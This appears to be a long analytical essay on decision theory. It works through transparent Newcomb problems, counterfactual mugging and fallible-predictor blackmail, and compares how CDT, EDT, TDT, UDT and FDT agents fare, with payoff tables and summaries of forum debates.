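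The agent that two-boxes in this example makes the same mistake as an updating agent that refuses to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. The Predictor's error works like Omega's coin. An agent convinced that an error has occurred ignores the 99% of cases in which a disposition to one-box would have led the Predictor to fill the box, just as an agent that has seen heads ignores what it would have earned on tails. TDT usually leads to the right choice with a transparent box because the box's contents depend on the agent's output, whereas the coin never does.

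Counterfactual mugging changes little when Omega makes mistakes. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the problem as a short program, and the agent must look inside Omega's prediction routine to judge its accuracy. Paying costs $100 on heads. On tails, being disposed to pay adds $10,000 times the resulting increase in the probability that Omega predicts payment. The coin is fair, so paying is better if that increase exceeds 0.01, which it does if Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time. At 1% error, an agent disposed to pay averages $5,000 and one disposed to refuse averages $150. Even when Omega is perfect, an agent can be asked to pay and refuse, because heads comes up half the time under either policy. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses at every error rate.

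A UDT agent that chooses a whole policy doesn't have to estimate c, because its prior opinion about whether it would one-box doesn't enter the calculation. It compares the four averages in the table, calculated from its position before it sees anything. At 1% error it picks the conformist policy, so it one-boxes if the box is full.

### Simulating the agent with an empty box

Suppose the Predictor simulates the agent in front of an empty box B and fills the real box if and only if the simulated agent leaves the $1,000 behind.

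| Policy | Perfect Predictor | 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Rebel | $1,001,000 | $990,990 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The rebel goes from last place to first. It gets the million because it would leave the $1,000 behind if box B were empty, and it can take both boxes when B is full because the Predictor doesn't check what it does in that case. Its lead over the one-boxer is $1,000(1 − e), which approaches $1,000 as the Predictor improves, so the best policy is unique even at zero error. The conformist and the two-boxer still tie at zero error, since neither ever sees a full box, but both are about a million dollars behind the rebel, so the agent never needs to break the tie.

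An agent may not know which box the Predictor simulates. Let w be the agent's probability that the Predictor uses Drescher's rule, and suppose the Predictor otherwise simulates an empty box. At 1% error, the one-boxer averages $990,000 under both rules, while the conformist and the rebel each do very badly under one of them. The conformist is best only if w exceeds about 99.999%, and the rebel only if w is below about 0.1%. For any w in between, the agent should plan to one-box whatever it sees, even though the one-boxer is never the sole winner when the rule is known.

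A Predictor could also simulate both situations, a case that *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* works through. The one-boxer gets a full box and the two-boxer an empty one. The rebel would falsify either forecast and the conformist would fulfil either, so the Predictor needs a default for these two. If it instead tests one situation at a time and stops as soon as the agent's act matches the forecast, the conformist gets whichever box the Predictor tests first. With a perfect Predictor, the conformist therefore gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 depending on a convention it can't control.

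A comment in the forum thread *Counterfactual strategies* describes a similar game, in which an agent that would contradict every prediction finds the room full of hornets. If Omega simulates both cases and picks a self-consistent prediction, an agent can make sure it never sees an empty box by being ready to leave the $1,000 behind if it did. With a perfect Omega, this readiness costs nothing because the agent never has to act on it. At 1% error it costs $10 on average, but it protects the agent from a convention under which the conformist would average $10,990.

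The convention can determine whether the agent's choice matters. In the discussion under Drescher's post, Yudkowsky describes a problem in which the agent must pick red or green after hearing that a simulation of it, given the same information, picked the wrong color and was shot. If Omega defines the wrong color as whatever the simulation picks, the agent dies whatever its policy. Drescher calls this a toss-up between two equally bad options. The choice matters if Omega instead fixes the right color at random beforehand and speaks only if the simulation picks the wrong color after hearing the message. An agent that always answers "green" then survives half the time. An agent that answers "green" on hearing the message and "red" on hearing nothing always dies, because Omega speaks when red is right and stays silent when green is right.

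Yudkowsky thought this second kind of reasoning lay outside TDT as it then stood, because the best answer depends on what the agent would have done in another branch. He also wrote that whenever an agent can see an effect of its decision before deciding, the problem must specify how Omega simulates the possible versions of the agent and which consistent version it makes real.

CDT agents may choose differently if they might be inside the simulation. Under Drescher's rule, an agent looking at a full box may be the simulated one. If it cares about the money its real counterpart will get and gives probability z to being simulated, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 with probability z and costs $1,000 with probability 1 − z, so one-boxing is better if z exceeds 1 in 1,001. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* puts the probability above one half, and at two thirds if the Predictor runs two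 simulations, so on this view even a CDT agent one-boxes. If the Predictor simulates only the empty box, an agent looking at a full one knows that it is real and can safely take both. The post expresses less certainty that CDT and EDT agents would recognize that they will make the same choice at every stage.

### A digit of pi

A transparent box can carry information about things other than the agent's choice. In one of Arbital's examples, the agent resolves to take only box B if the S&P 500 rises that day and both boxes if it falls. An agent that sees a full box can then infer that the market will rise and buy call options before the close. If the market rises on half of all days, the agent gives up an average of $499,500 from the boxes by following this policy. But the agent doesn't think that it can move the market by choosing one box or two.

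Drescher built a problem in which a TDT agent makes a mistake of just this kind. The Predictor runs D, a perfect simulation of the agent's decision computation C. D is true if the agent would one-box on seeing a full box B. The Predictor also picks a very large number i and runs a computation E, which is true if the i-th digit of pi is zero. It fills box B if exactly one of D and E is true. The agent knows i but cannot calculate the digit, so it gives E a 10% probability of being true. It also badly wants the digit to be zero.

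Yudkowsky had told Drescher that a computation D depends on C if supposing different outputs of C would let the agent infer new facts about the output of D. By this definition, the digit of pi depends on the agent's choice:

1. The agent sees a full box, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. If it supposes that it one-boxes, D is true, so E is false.
3. If it supposes that it two-boxes, D is false, so E is true.

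When the TDT agent sets C to "take both," it must therefore set the digit to zero. If it values a zero digit at $1 billion, it compares $1,000,000 for one box with $1,001,000 plus $1 billion for both, and takes both boxes to change a digit of pi. Drescher describes an agent with a strong preference about the digit, but the calculation goes wrong even without one, because the box is full under both suppositions and two-boxing yields $1,000 more.

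In the comments, Dai models the same problem for a UDT agent as a program that takes i as input. The program checks the digit, runs the prediction, and uses both results to decide whether box B is full. It then calls the agent with the message "box contains $1M" or "box is empty" and adds up the payout, including $1 billion if the digit is zero. The UDT agent looks for the responses that give this program the highest average payout. It should clearly take both boxes if B is empty, so only its response to a full box remains to be decided.

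| Response to a full box | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

The table leaves out the billion, which adds an average of $100 million to both rows and so cannot affect the choice. A UDT agent ignores the message it has received when working out what depends on its output. It never uses the fact that the box is full to link its choice to the digit, so it one-boxes.

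These averages match those of a transparent-box problem with a 10% error rate, because the digit has the same effect as the Predictor's errors. It reverses the filling rule one time in ten, and the agent cannot affect it. Every two-boxer who sees the million therefore has a zero digit, so a commenter asked why an agent who already sees the million shouldn't two-box and join them. The commenter agreed that one-boxing was right in the original problem with a perfect Predictor, since no two-boxer ever gets the million there. Drescher replied that if the agent two-boxed, the box would probably have been empty, even though the agent can see that it is full. He added that this was the old dispute about transparent boxes. Across many trials, 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers get the million, and the digit is zero for a tenth of each group.

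Yudkowsky accepted the problem as an unfinished part of his theory and suggested two repairs. One was to build a graph of mathematics showing which facts make other facts true, so that the agent could tell which facts would change with its decision. The other, which he preferred, was to treat facts learned by observation differently from facts learned by proof. The agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true because it has looked at a box, so the graph should show the box as a common effect of D and E. Changing D would then change the box but not the digit.

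Drescher doubted that the distinction between learning something by mathematics and learning it by observation would hold. If an automatic theorem prover tells the agent that a conjecture is true, it is unclear whether the agent has learned this by mathematics or by observing a screen. The Predictor might also have proved that the laws and initial conditions of the universe lead to a full box, and told the agent so while the agent's eyes were closed.

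Yudkowsky then offered a more specific rule: once any physical process has computed the agent's decision, its effects are drawn as ordinary physical effects, which the agent may follow forward but not backward. He conceded that this looked ad hoc, but it helped with another case, in which Omega has simulated the agent and Agent X and reports that they make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. X may be only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, so the match doesn't mean that cooperating would make X cooperate. Drescher thought neither repair was precise enough to determine what a revised TDT agent would do in a given problem.

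A later commenter proposed a stricter version, in which the agent may infer one mathematical fact from another only by proof, never through something it has observed. Another commenter replied with a game in which following this rule loses money. The agent picks a box C, numbered 0, 1 or 2. A hidden computation E also returns 0, 1 or 2, and D is a perfect prediction of C. The prize is 10^((E + C) mod 3) dollars, so it is $1, $10 or $100. A screen displays (E − D) mod 3.

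If the agent is not allowed to infer anything about E from the screen, it can only guess and wins $37 on average. But it can win $100 every time by picking the number one above the number on the screen, or 0 if the screen shows 2. If the screen shows 0, for example, E equals D. The agent picks 1, so D and E are both 1, the exponent is 2, and it wins $100. An agent that evaluates whole policies can find this rule without needing permission to reason backward. For each possible value of E, only one number on the screen is consistent with the rule, and the rule earns $100 in all three cases.

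UDT has a related difficulty. Drescher objected that Dai's program assumes its answer by using the same code S for both the agent and the Predictor. Another program could give the Predictor separate code, S₁, that happens to produce the same output as S. The two programs describe the same physical events and pay the same amount for what the agent actually does. They differ only in what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise, and the second program favors two-boxing.

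Dai replied that a real agent would consider every possible world program and look for those that call it with its present memories and observations. In a stylized problem, he assumes that Omega has already given the agent good enough evidence about which program it is in. Another commenter argued that if two translations of a problem lead to different answers, the problem must be underspecified. Drescher thought the theory was incomplete instead, because the problem fully describes the physical set-up and a decision theory should specify how to work out what would follow from each choice. He agreed that Dai had chosen the right program for the digit problem, but said that the theory still had to explain why it was right.

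## Threats from a predictor that sometimes errs

A blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to inflict a loss of $100,000 on anyone who refuses. Before sending any letters, the blackmailer forecasts how each possible victim would respond, and tries to write only to those who would pay. The forecast is wrong with probability e, for payers and refusers alike. The blackmailer carries out the threat against every victim who refuses and no one else. The victim sees the result of the forecast before acting, like an agent looking at a transparent box.

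### When refusing is the best policy

An agent whose policy is to pay gets a letter whenever the forecast is right, so it loses an average of $1,000(1 − e). An agent whose policy is to refuse gets a letter only when the forecast is wrong, and loses an average of $100,000e. Refusing is better when

e/(1 − e) < 0.01,

which means that e must be below 1/101, or about 0.0099. At an error rate of 0.5%, refusing costs $500 on average and paying costs $995. At 1%, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $990, so the agent should pay. With a perfect forecast, refusing costs nothing and paying costs $1,000. There is no tie at zero error, so a very small chance of error doesn't change the verdict.

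If the blackmailer demands D and threatens a loss of L, refusing is best when e is below D/(D + L). For a demand of $1,000, the limits are:

| Threatened loss | Refusing is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9.1% |
| $100,000 | 0.99% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000,000 | 0.001% |

A blackmailer can therefore defeat a policy of refusal by threatening more, without forecasting any better. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the Predictor needs to be right only 50.05% of the time to make one-boxing worthwhile. One-boxing requires only a small difference between two probabilities, whereas refusing requires a large ratio, with a payer more than 100 times as likely as a refuser to get the letter. If a timid blackmailer overlooks half the people who would pay, refusing is best only if fewer than 0.5% of refusers get a letter by mistake.

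Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas," but the inequality implies that an FDT agent with accurate beliefs will pay a blackmailer who errs too often. CDT and EDT agents pay at every error rate because, once the letter has arrived, they compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $100,000.

The original TDT updates on the letter before choosing, which causes more trouble here than it did with transparent boxes. An agent that expected to one-box had good reason to trust the full box, whereas an agent that expects to refuse has good reason to think the letter is a mistake. Suppose the error rate is 0.1%, which is low enough to make refusing the best policy. If the agent gave itself an even chance of paying before it saw the letter, it concludes that the forecast was almost certainly right, calculates an expected loss of $999 from paying and $100 from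 refusing, and refuses. If it gave itself only a 1% chance of paying, it puts the chance of a wrong forecast at 9%, calculates an expected loss of about $910 from paying and $9,000 from refusing, and pays. An agent that is confident it will refuse therefore has reason to pay, and one that is confident it will pay has reason to refuse. FDT and UDT agents avoid this instability because they compare policies without first conditioning on the letter.

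Schwarz describes a victim who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and the victim knows that no similar situation will ever arise, so a reputation for refusing is worthless. Schwarz says that refusing would be insane, because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

The blackmailer's reliability matters more than the example suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is best only when the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million times. If the blackmailer errs once in 10,000 times, a policy of refusing costs $100 on average and a policy of paying costs just under $1, so the FDT agent pays, as Schwarz thinks it should. Schwarz disagrees with FDT only about blackmailers who are much more accurate than that.

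Schwarz also points out that an agent doesn't need FDT to deter blackmail. A CDT agent that is proud or vengeful enough will refuse because it prefers refusing, and a blackmailer who foresees this won't threaten it. With the figures above, the agent would have to value defiance at more than $99,000. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about what happens to others, and he expects it to do well in a world like ours.

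### A threat that costs the blackmailer nothing

These calculations assume that the blackmailer wants to avoid writing to refusers, but that depends on the blackmailer's payoffs. Let k be the blackmailer's loss from threatening someone who refuses, including the loss from carrying out the threat, and suppose for now that the forecast is perfect. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the blackmailer's second.

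| | Blackmailer writes | Blackmailer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's policy is to pay | −$1,000, +$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Agent's policy is to refuse | −$100,000, −k | $0, $0 |

If k is zero, the blackmailer gets nothing by writing to a refuser and nothing by staying silent, so the two options tie. If the blackmailer stays silent when indifferent, refusers lose nothing and the agent should refuse. If the blackmailer writes when indifferent, every refuser loses $100,000 and the agent should pay. The blackmailer does equally well under both rules. If the blackmailer breaks the tie at random and writes with probability s, refusing costs $100,000 × s on average, so refusing is the best policy only if s is below 1%.

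A positive k breaks the tie in the refuser's favor. The decision theorist who proposed pragmatic FDT in July 2026 relied on such a cost in a story about ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the criminal has wasted a hack and risks bad publicity and police attention. The criminal therefore predicts the company's response first and doesn't attack if it would refuse. The author says he added these costs to give the criminal a reason to leave refusers alone.

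The cost k needed to deter the blackmailer from writing to refusers depends on the error rate. If the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a payer for a refuser, a letter to an apparent refuser has some chance of bringing in $1,000. When k is zero, any such chance, however small, breaks the tie in favor of writing, so the blackmailer writes to everybody, including refusers.

Suppose that half of all possible victims would pay and the error rate is 0.5%. Then one in 200 apparent refusers would actually pay, so writing to apparent refusers is profitable unless k exceeds about $5. This is true even though the error rate is low enough that refusing is the best policy against a blackmailer who doesn't write to apparent refusers. If nobody would pay, any positive cost would stop the blackmailer from writing. A refuser's safety therefore depends partly on how many other people would pay.

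### Strong and weak Stackelberg equilibrium

Game theorists have studied this kind of tie in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and chooses the best reply. In security applications, the leader may be a defender who commits to a pattern of patrols, and the follower may be an attacker who picks a target. A victim whose policy the blackmailer can forecast is in the leader's position, even though it acts second, because the blackmailer decides whether to write based on that policy.

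*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) explains that when several replies are equally good for the follower, the solution depends on a convention. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favor in a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium and against the leader in a *weak* one. If a threat costs the blackmailer nothing, then in the strong equilibrium the agent refuses, the blackmailer stays silent, and the agent loses nothing. In the weak equilibrium, the agent pays $1,000. Anyone who assumes that refusal protects the agent from a costless threat is therefore assuming the strong equilibrium.

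The assumption that an indifferent follower will do the leader a favor is usually defended on the grounds that the leader doesn't need one. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) claims that an arbitrarily small change in the leader's commitment can always make the follower strictly prefer one of its best replies. For example, a defender who wants the attacker to choose a particular target can guard it very slightly less and the other targets slightly more. The defender gives up almost nothing, and the attacker is no longer indifferent. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) says more cautiously that such a change "often" works, and credits this claim to a 2004 analysis by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir.

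Even if the agent is allowed to randomize, the defense fails for a costless threat. Suppose the agent commits to refusing with probability r and paying otherwise. Writing to it is worth

$1,000(1 − r) − kr

to the blackmailer, and staying silent is worth nothing. If k is zero, writing is worth more than silence whenever r is below 1, and the same when r is exactly 1. The agent can make the blackmailer strictly prefer to write by refusing slightly less often, but nothing it does can make the blackmailer strictly prefer silence.

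Guo and colleagues call a target *inducible* if some commitment by the defender makes it the attacker's only best choice. The blackmailer's silence is not inducible, because writing is never worse for the blackmailer and is sometimes better. They also define the *utility guarantee* of a commitment as the best payoff the defender can secure by committing to something arbitrarily close to it, if ties go against the defender. Refusing a costless threat has a guarantee of −$100,000, because a blackmailer will write to a defender who refuses 99.999% of the time. Paying has a guarantee of −$1,000. Guo and colleagues recommend the commitment with the best guarantee, which here is paying.

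In one of Guo and colleagues' patrol examples, a defender has a single patrol and four possible routes, some covering several targets. The strong equilibrium gives the defender a payoff of −1/3 if the attacker breaks a tie by choosing one particular target. But the defender can't reduce the cover on that target without also exposing another, which the attacker would then prefer. Small adjustments secure only about −2/3, while a quite different plan gets arbitrarily close to −1/2. When Guo and colleagues generated random games in ten further settings, the strong equilibrium payoff exceeded what the defender's strategy could secure in between 18% and 38% of them. The defender has this problem because its routes constrain it. The blackmailer's victim is free to adopt any policy, but the blackmailer loses nothing by making the threat, whichever policy the victim adopts.

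If k is positive, the usual defense works. The blackmailer strictly prefers silence whenever r exceeds 1,000/(1,000 + k), which is about 99% if k is $10 and 50% if k is $1,000. An agent that always refuses does no better than one that refuses slightly less often but stays above the threshold, since neither gets a letter.

A cost of exactly zero almost never occurs. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, restate von Stengel and Zamir's result that, for almost all payoffs, the leader (here, the agent) can do as well when ties go against it as when they go in its favor, or at least come arbitrarily close. Costless blackmail is one of the exceptions. Even when there is no exact tie, the agent has to know whether k is positive or negative. If k is one cent, the agent should refuse, and its best payoff is $0 under both conventions. If k is minus one cent, because the blackmailer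 slightly enjoys carrying out threats, the agent should pay, and its best payoff is a loss of $1,000 under both.

Bulinski and colleagues add that a strong equilibrium can be fragile even when the two values agree. They call it *unstable* if the follower has another best reply that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that for almost all payoffs the leader has a single best commitment, which is stable if it is a definite act and unstable if it involves randomizing. Refusing a costless threat is a definite act, but it is unstable, which can happen only because the payoffs contain an exact tie. A positive k makes it stable, but they warn that a follower who makes small sacrifices, perhaps through imperfect decision-making, can still do the leader great harm. If k is one cent, a blackmailer can inflict a loss of $100,000 by giving up a cent. If the blackmailer might choose any reply that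 pays within $10 of the best one, refusing is safe only when k is more than $10.

### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT uses a Predictor who follows a fixed rule and so has no tie to break. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but the Predictor has put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She is wrong once in 10²⁴ predictions. The agent sees a bomb in Left, which will burn them to death if they take that box, and finds a note in which the Predictor explains that she predicted Right.

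As a choice between policies, the problem is the same as blackmail with a demand of $100. An agent that would take Right on seeing the bomb almost always sees it and pays, while an agent that would take Left almost never sees it and pays nothing. If the agent values its life at V, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of V × 10⁻²⁴, which is below $100 as long as V is less than about $10²⁶. For a life valued at $10 million, the expected cost is $10⁻¹⁷, so an FDT agent takes Left.

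This verdict holds only if the Predictor is extraordinarily accurate. If a life is worth $10 million, an FDT agent should take Right when the error rate exceeds about one in 100,000. At an error rate of 1%, the policy of taking Left would cost $100,000 on average, compared with $99 for the policy of taking Right.

MacAskill objects that none of this should matter to an agent looking at the bomb. The agent knows that taking Left will kill it and that taking Right will cost $100, so it has no uncertainty for an expected value to average over. A lower error rate e strengthens the argument for the policy and reduces the number of agents who take Left and see a bomb, but each of those agents is in the same position. The objection therefore applies equally at every positive e and disappears only at e = 0, when no such agent exists.

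In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed this objection on the forum LessWrong, starting a long exchange. In another case he gives with the same structure, a predictor puts everyone to sleep and simulates whether each person, thirty years after waking, would painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time and wakes only the people it predicts would do so. By the policy calculation, it is better to be disposed to cut off the leg unless losing the leg is worse than losing about 99.9% of the value of waking up. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is absurd, because a person deciding whether to cut off a leg is already awake.

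He accepts that such a disposition may be useful. In his view, a decision theory should identify the rational act at the time of choosing, and it can be rational to give in to a blackmailer even if it would have been better to be someone who wouldn't. He adds that among agents facing the bomb, those who follow CDT or EDT do far better than those who follow FDT.

The writer who proposed the ransomware story replied that the policy kills one agent in 10²⁴ but saves each of the others $100. An agent that commits itself in a game often accepts a loss in one branch to gain in the rest. Whether one should honor a commitment that is no longer beneficial is an old question in game theory, and he doesn't think the word "rational" can settle it. His story makes the bomb look less strange, but partly because it adds costs for the criminal. A criminal with no costs could attack refusers as readily as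 payers, so refusing would protect nobody.

He also observes that the Predictor's note can be informative only if she forecasts what the agent would do after reading it. If she wrote the same note before making any forecast, it would give the agent no information about what is in Left, and the agent could ignore it. The visible bomb has to depend on a forecast of how the agent would react to seeing it, as in Drescher's transparent-box problem. A commenter asked why an FDT agent shouldn't adopt the rule "take Left, unless there is evidence of a bomb." An agent with that rule would take Right on seeing the bomb, so the Predictor would put a bomb in Left and the agent would pay $100 to take Right.

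*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends FDT by restricting the problems that count. It excludes problems that reward a particular theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and requires that predictors simulate the agent perfectly and don't deceive it about which problem it faces. If deception is allowed, one can build a problem to make any theory win. For example, "Newcomb's Revenge" pays $1,000,000 to agents who would two-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and "Newcomb's Apology" pays the same amount to those who would one-box. The two cancel out if they are equally likely.

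The post's defense of taking Left in Bomb assumes that predictors simulate the agent perfectly. Under that assumption, an agent disposed to take Left never sees a bomb, so the defense leaves out the case MacAskill asks about. The post is more persuasive about imperfect predictors when it turns to ordinary life, where people constantly reveal what rules they follow, sometimes by publishing essays about when they would pay a blackmailer, and employers and drivers act on what they learn. One commenter, raising MacAskill's point about predictors that don't run the agent's algorithm, argued that an FDT agent has no reason to pay a driver after the ride if the driver only read the agent's face. Another suggested that CDT and FDT answer different questions, because CDT evaluates acts in a given situation and FDT evaluates algorithms across all situations.

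Some defenders of FDT argue instead that the agent should take Left because, as with the transparent boxes, it may be the Predictor's simulation. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he knows he isn't a simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't. A commenter answered that if the agent could notice this difference and act on it, the simulation wouldn't reliably predict what the agent does.

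Even if the agent can't tell whether it is simulated, this argument doesn't give a CDT agent a clear reason to take Left, because the agent's calculation supports whichever act it expects to choose. Suppose that the simulated agent always sees a bomb and cares about what happens to the real one. A CDT agent that expects to take Right should think it is as likely to be real as simulated, because both versions see the bomb. Taking Left would then be equally likely to kill it or to save the real agent $100, so it takes Right. A CDT agent that expects to take Left should be almost certain that it is simulated, because the real version almost never sees a bomb, so it takes Left.

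### XOR blackmail

In ordinary blackmail, refusing is best only at low error rates because each mistaken letter brings a loss of $100,000 that the agent could have avoided. XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, removes that link. An agent has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000, and sends the letter if exactly one of these statements is true:

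- She has no termites and would pay.
- She has termites and would refuse.

The agent learns this rule from the letter. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two.") Receiving the letter means that she has no termites if she is disposed to pay, and that she has them if she is disposed to refuse. An EDT agent who gets the letter therefore pays, because she treats paying as evidence that she has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because their response to the letter cannot affect whether the house has termites.

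*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that presents FDT to philosophers, gives the expected cost of refusing as $1,000,000t and of paying as $1,000,000t + $1,000, where t is the probability of termites. The second figure is slightly too high because it charges the payer $1,000 even when no letter comes. With a perfect predictor, a payer gets the letter only if she has no termites, so refusing saves an average of $1,000(1 − t).

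Yudkowsky and Soares assume a perfect predictor and call it "a trivial exercise" to replace it with a fallible one. The result is worth having, because it differs so much from the result for ordinary blackmail. If the forecast of her response is wrong with probability e, a payer gets the letter when she has no termites and the forecast is right, or when she has termites and the forecast is wrong. Refusing therefore saves an average of

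$1,000 × [(1 − t)(1 − e) + te].

The expression in brackets is the probability that a payer gets a letter. Refusing is better whenever that probability is above zero, and the error rate changes only the amount saved. If the chance of termites is 10%, the figures are:

| Error rate | Average saving from refusing | What an EDT agent does on getting the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 | Pays |
| 1% | $892 | Pays |
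| 50% | $500 | Refuses |
| 100% | $100 | Refuses |

At a 1% error rate, an EDT agent who has received the letter puts the chance of termites at about 0.1% if she pays and 92% if she refuses, so the apparent benefit of paying is over $900,000. She keeps paying until the predictor's accuracy falls to about 50.14%, when paying no longer lowers her estimate of the chance of termites enough to justify $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares call EDT agents systematically exploitable for this reason. They mean that the agents lose money to another party, and the errors considered here prevent this only if the predictor is barely better than chance.

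In XOR blackmail, the predictor's tie-breaking rule doesn't matter either. Suppose the predictor gains nothing from refusers and decides arbitrarily whether to send them letters. In ordinary blackmail, that decision could cost a refuser $100,000, but in XOR blackmail, getting a letter doesn't cost a refuser any money.

### Threats between two TDT agents

Refusing works against a blackmailer who responds to the victim's policy. If the blackmailer writes to everyone, refusing prevents no letters and the agent should pay. Suppose the agent assigns probability h to facing this stubborn kind of blackmailer and 1 − h to facing one who predicts perfectly and never writes to refusers. Refusing costs $100,000h on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent should refuse only if h is below 1%. Stubbornness, prediction errors and unfavorable tie-breaking all weaken the case for refusing in the same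 way, because each makes a refuser more likely to get a letter.

A blackmailer who follows TDT may have a reason to send the threat unconditionally. If the victim would give in to a blackmailer who always sends it, always sending it looks like a good policy, by the same reasoning that makes always refusing look good to the victim. A forum contributor built a game to test this, in which agent A has a cookie worth 1 and agent B can send a letter demanding the cookie and threatening to destroy the universe if A refuses. If B sends the letter and A refuses, both get minus infinity. The contributor argued that the two positions are symmetric, since A's commitment never to give up the cookie is itself a threat to B that both will lose everything if B sends the letter. If TDT recommended that A refuse whatever happened, it would also recommend that B send the letter whatever happened, and the universe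 would end. The contributor concluded that TDT can't recommend unconditional refusal in this game.

A commenter on the post accepted that TDT agents might not avoid all such threats but rejected the argument from symmetry. In the commenter's view, an agent controls another agent's output only if both run the same computation on the same input. A and B are in different positions with different options, and even a small difference breaks the logical link between their choices. The commenter claimed that, for the same reason, TDT gives no answer in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs. That claim seems too strong if an imperfect copy can still be informative, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

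According to the same reply, the answer can also depend on which agent the analysis starts with. One can find B's best response to each algorithm that A might use, and then let A choose the algorithm that leads to the best result for A. This gives a definite answer, but it makes A the leader and B the follower, and starting with B reverses the roles. In the $1,000 blackmail problem with a positive k, a victim who leads will refuse to pay, and the blackmailer will stay silent. A blackmailer who leads will commit to writing to the victim, who will pay. If both act as leaders, the victim loses $100,000 and the blackmailer loses k.

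No chance of a clash is acceptable when the losses are infinite, but each side can weigh the risk when they are finite. A victim who expects the blackmailer to hold firm more than 1% of the time should give way. A blackmailer with a k of $1,000 should give way if the victim is more likely than not to hold firm. Each agent can use these thresholds to respond to a given belief about the other, but TDT doesn't specify what two agents who both reason this way should believe. The contributor who wrote the reply recalled hopes of extending TDT so that its agents could make mutually beneficial bargains without also making threats, but knew of no meaningful progress toward defining such an extension.

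## When the predictor simulates another agent of the same kind

In *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), the forum contributor drnickbone asked what happens if the Predictor simulates a different agent that follows the same theory as the one choosing. The Predictor, which has always told the truth, presents the usual two boxes and announces that it has already simulated an agent running TDT on this problem. It put the million in box B if and only if the simulated agent one-boxed. It doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose, and it never examines the agent who is choosing.

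A TDT agent treats the simulated choice as an output of its own procedure, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes. An agent that doesn't use TDT can follow the same reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. A CDT agent would take both boxes anyway, and an EDT agent does so because, once it knows how TDT agents choose, its own choice gives it no further evidence about box B.

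The TDT agent gets $1,000 less than an outsider does from the same offer, although nobody takes money from it. Dai's game with submitted programs had the same pattern, where the CDT program earned 6 and the TDT program earned 5.

No tie-breaking rule is needed here, because the TDT agent prefers one-boxing by $999,000 and the outsider prefers two-boxing by $1,000. Small errors don't change the result either. If the Predictor reverses the simulated agent's choice with probability e before filling the boxes, the TDT agent averages $1,000,000(1 − e) and the outsider averages $1,000 more. At a 1% error rate, they average $990,000 and $991,000. The outsider keeps this lead until e reaches 0.4995, when TDT agents start to two-box as well.

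drnickbone points out that box A could hold anything up to $1,000,000, in which case the outsider would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent. A larger prize makes the outsider's lead more fragile, though. Suppose box A holds $900,000. TDT agents then one-box only if the error rate is below 5%. At exactly 5%, one-boxing and two-boxing are each worth $950,000 to them. The outsider gets $1,850,000 if TDT agents one-box and $950,000 if they two-box. As the error rate passes 5%, the TDT agent's expected payoff changes smoothly while the outsider's drops by $900,000.

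Some commenters doubted that the problem was coherent. If the Predictor never lies, the simulated agent also heard a true announcement that the Predictor had already simulated a TDT agent. That requires an earlier simulation, and so on without end. One commenter suggested changing the announcement to "either I have simulated a TDT agent on this problem, or you are that simulation," which the Predictor can truthfully tell both agents.

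Another commenter argued that TDT wins after all, because the simulated agent also receives a million, for a total of $2,000,000 against the outsider's $1,001,000. But the Predictor can stop the simulation as soon as the simulated agent has chosen, and then there is only one payment. The simulated agent must not know that it is simulated. If it did, it could one-box for the benefit of the real agent, who could then safely take both boxes.

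### A simulated agent drawn from a population

The Predictor might instead pick the agent it simulates at random from a pool. Let s be the share of TDT agents in the pool, and suppose that everyone else in it two-boxes. To a TDT agent, this is an imperfect Predictor with lopsided errors. It is always right about two-boxing, but it is right about one-boxing only with probability s, because box B is full only if the Predictor happened to pick a TDT agent. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000s and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so a TDT agent one-boxes when

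s > 0.001.

The threshold is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. It stays the same if some other agents in the pool one-box for reasons of their own. These agents raise the chance that box B is full by the same amount whatever the TDT agent does, so they add equally to the expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing.

| Share of TDT agents in the pool | TDT agent if it one-boxes | TDT agent if it two-boxes | CDT agent |
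|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
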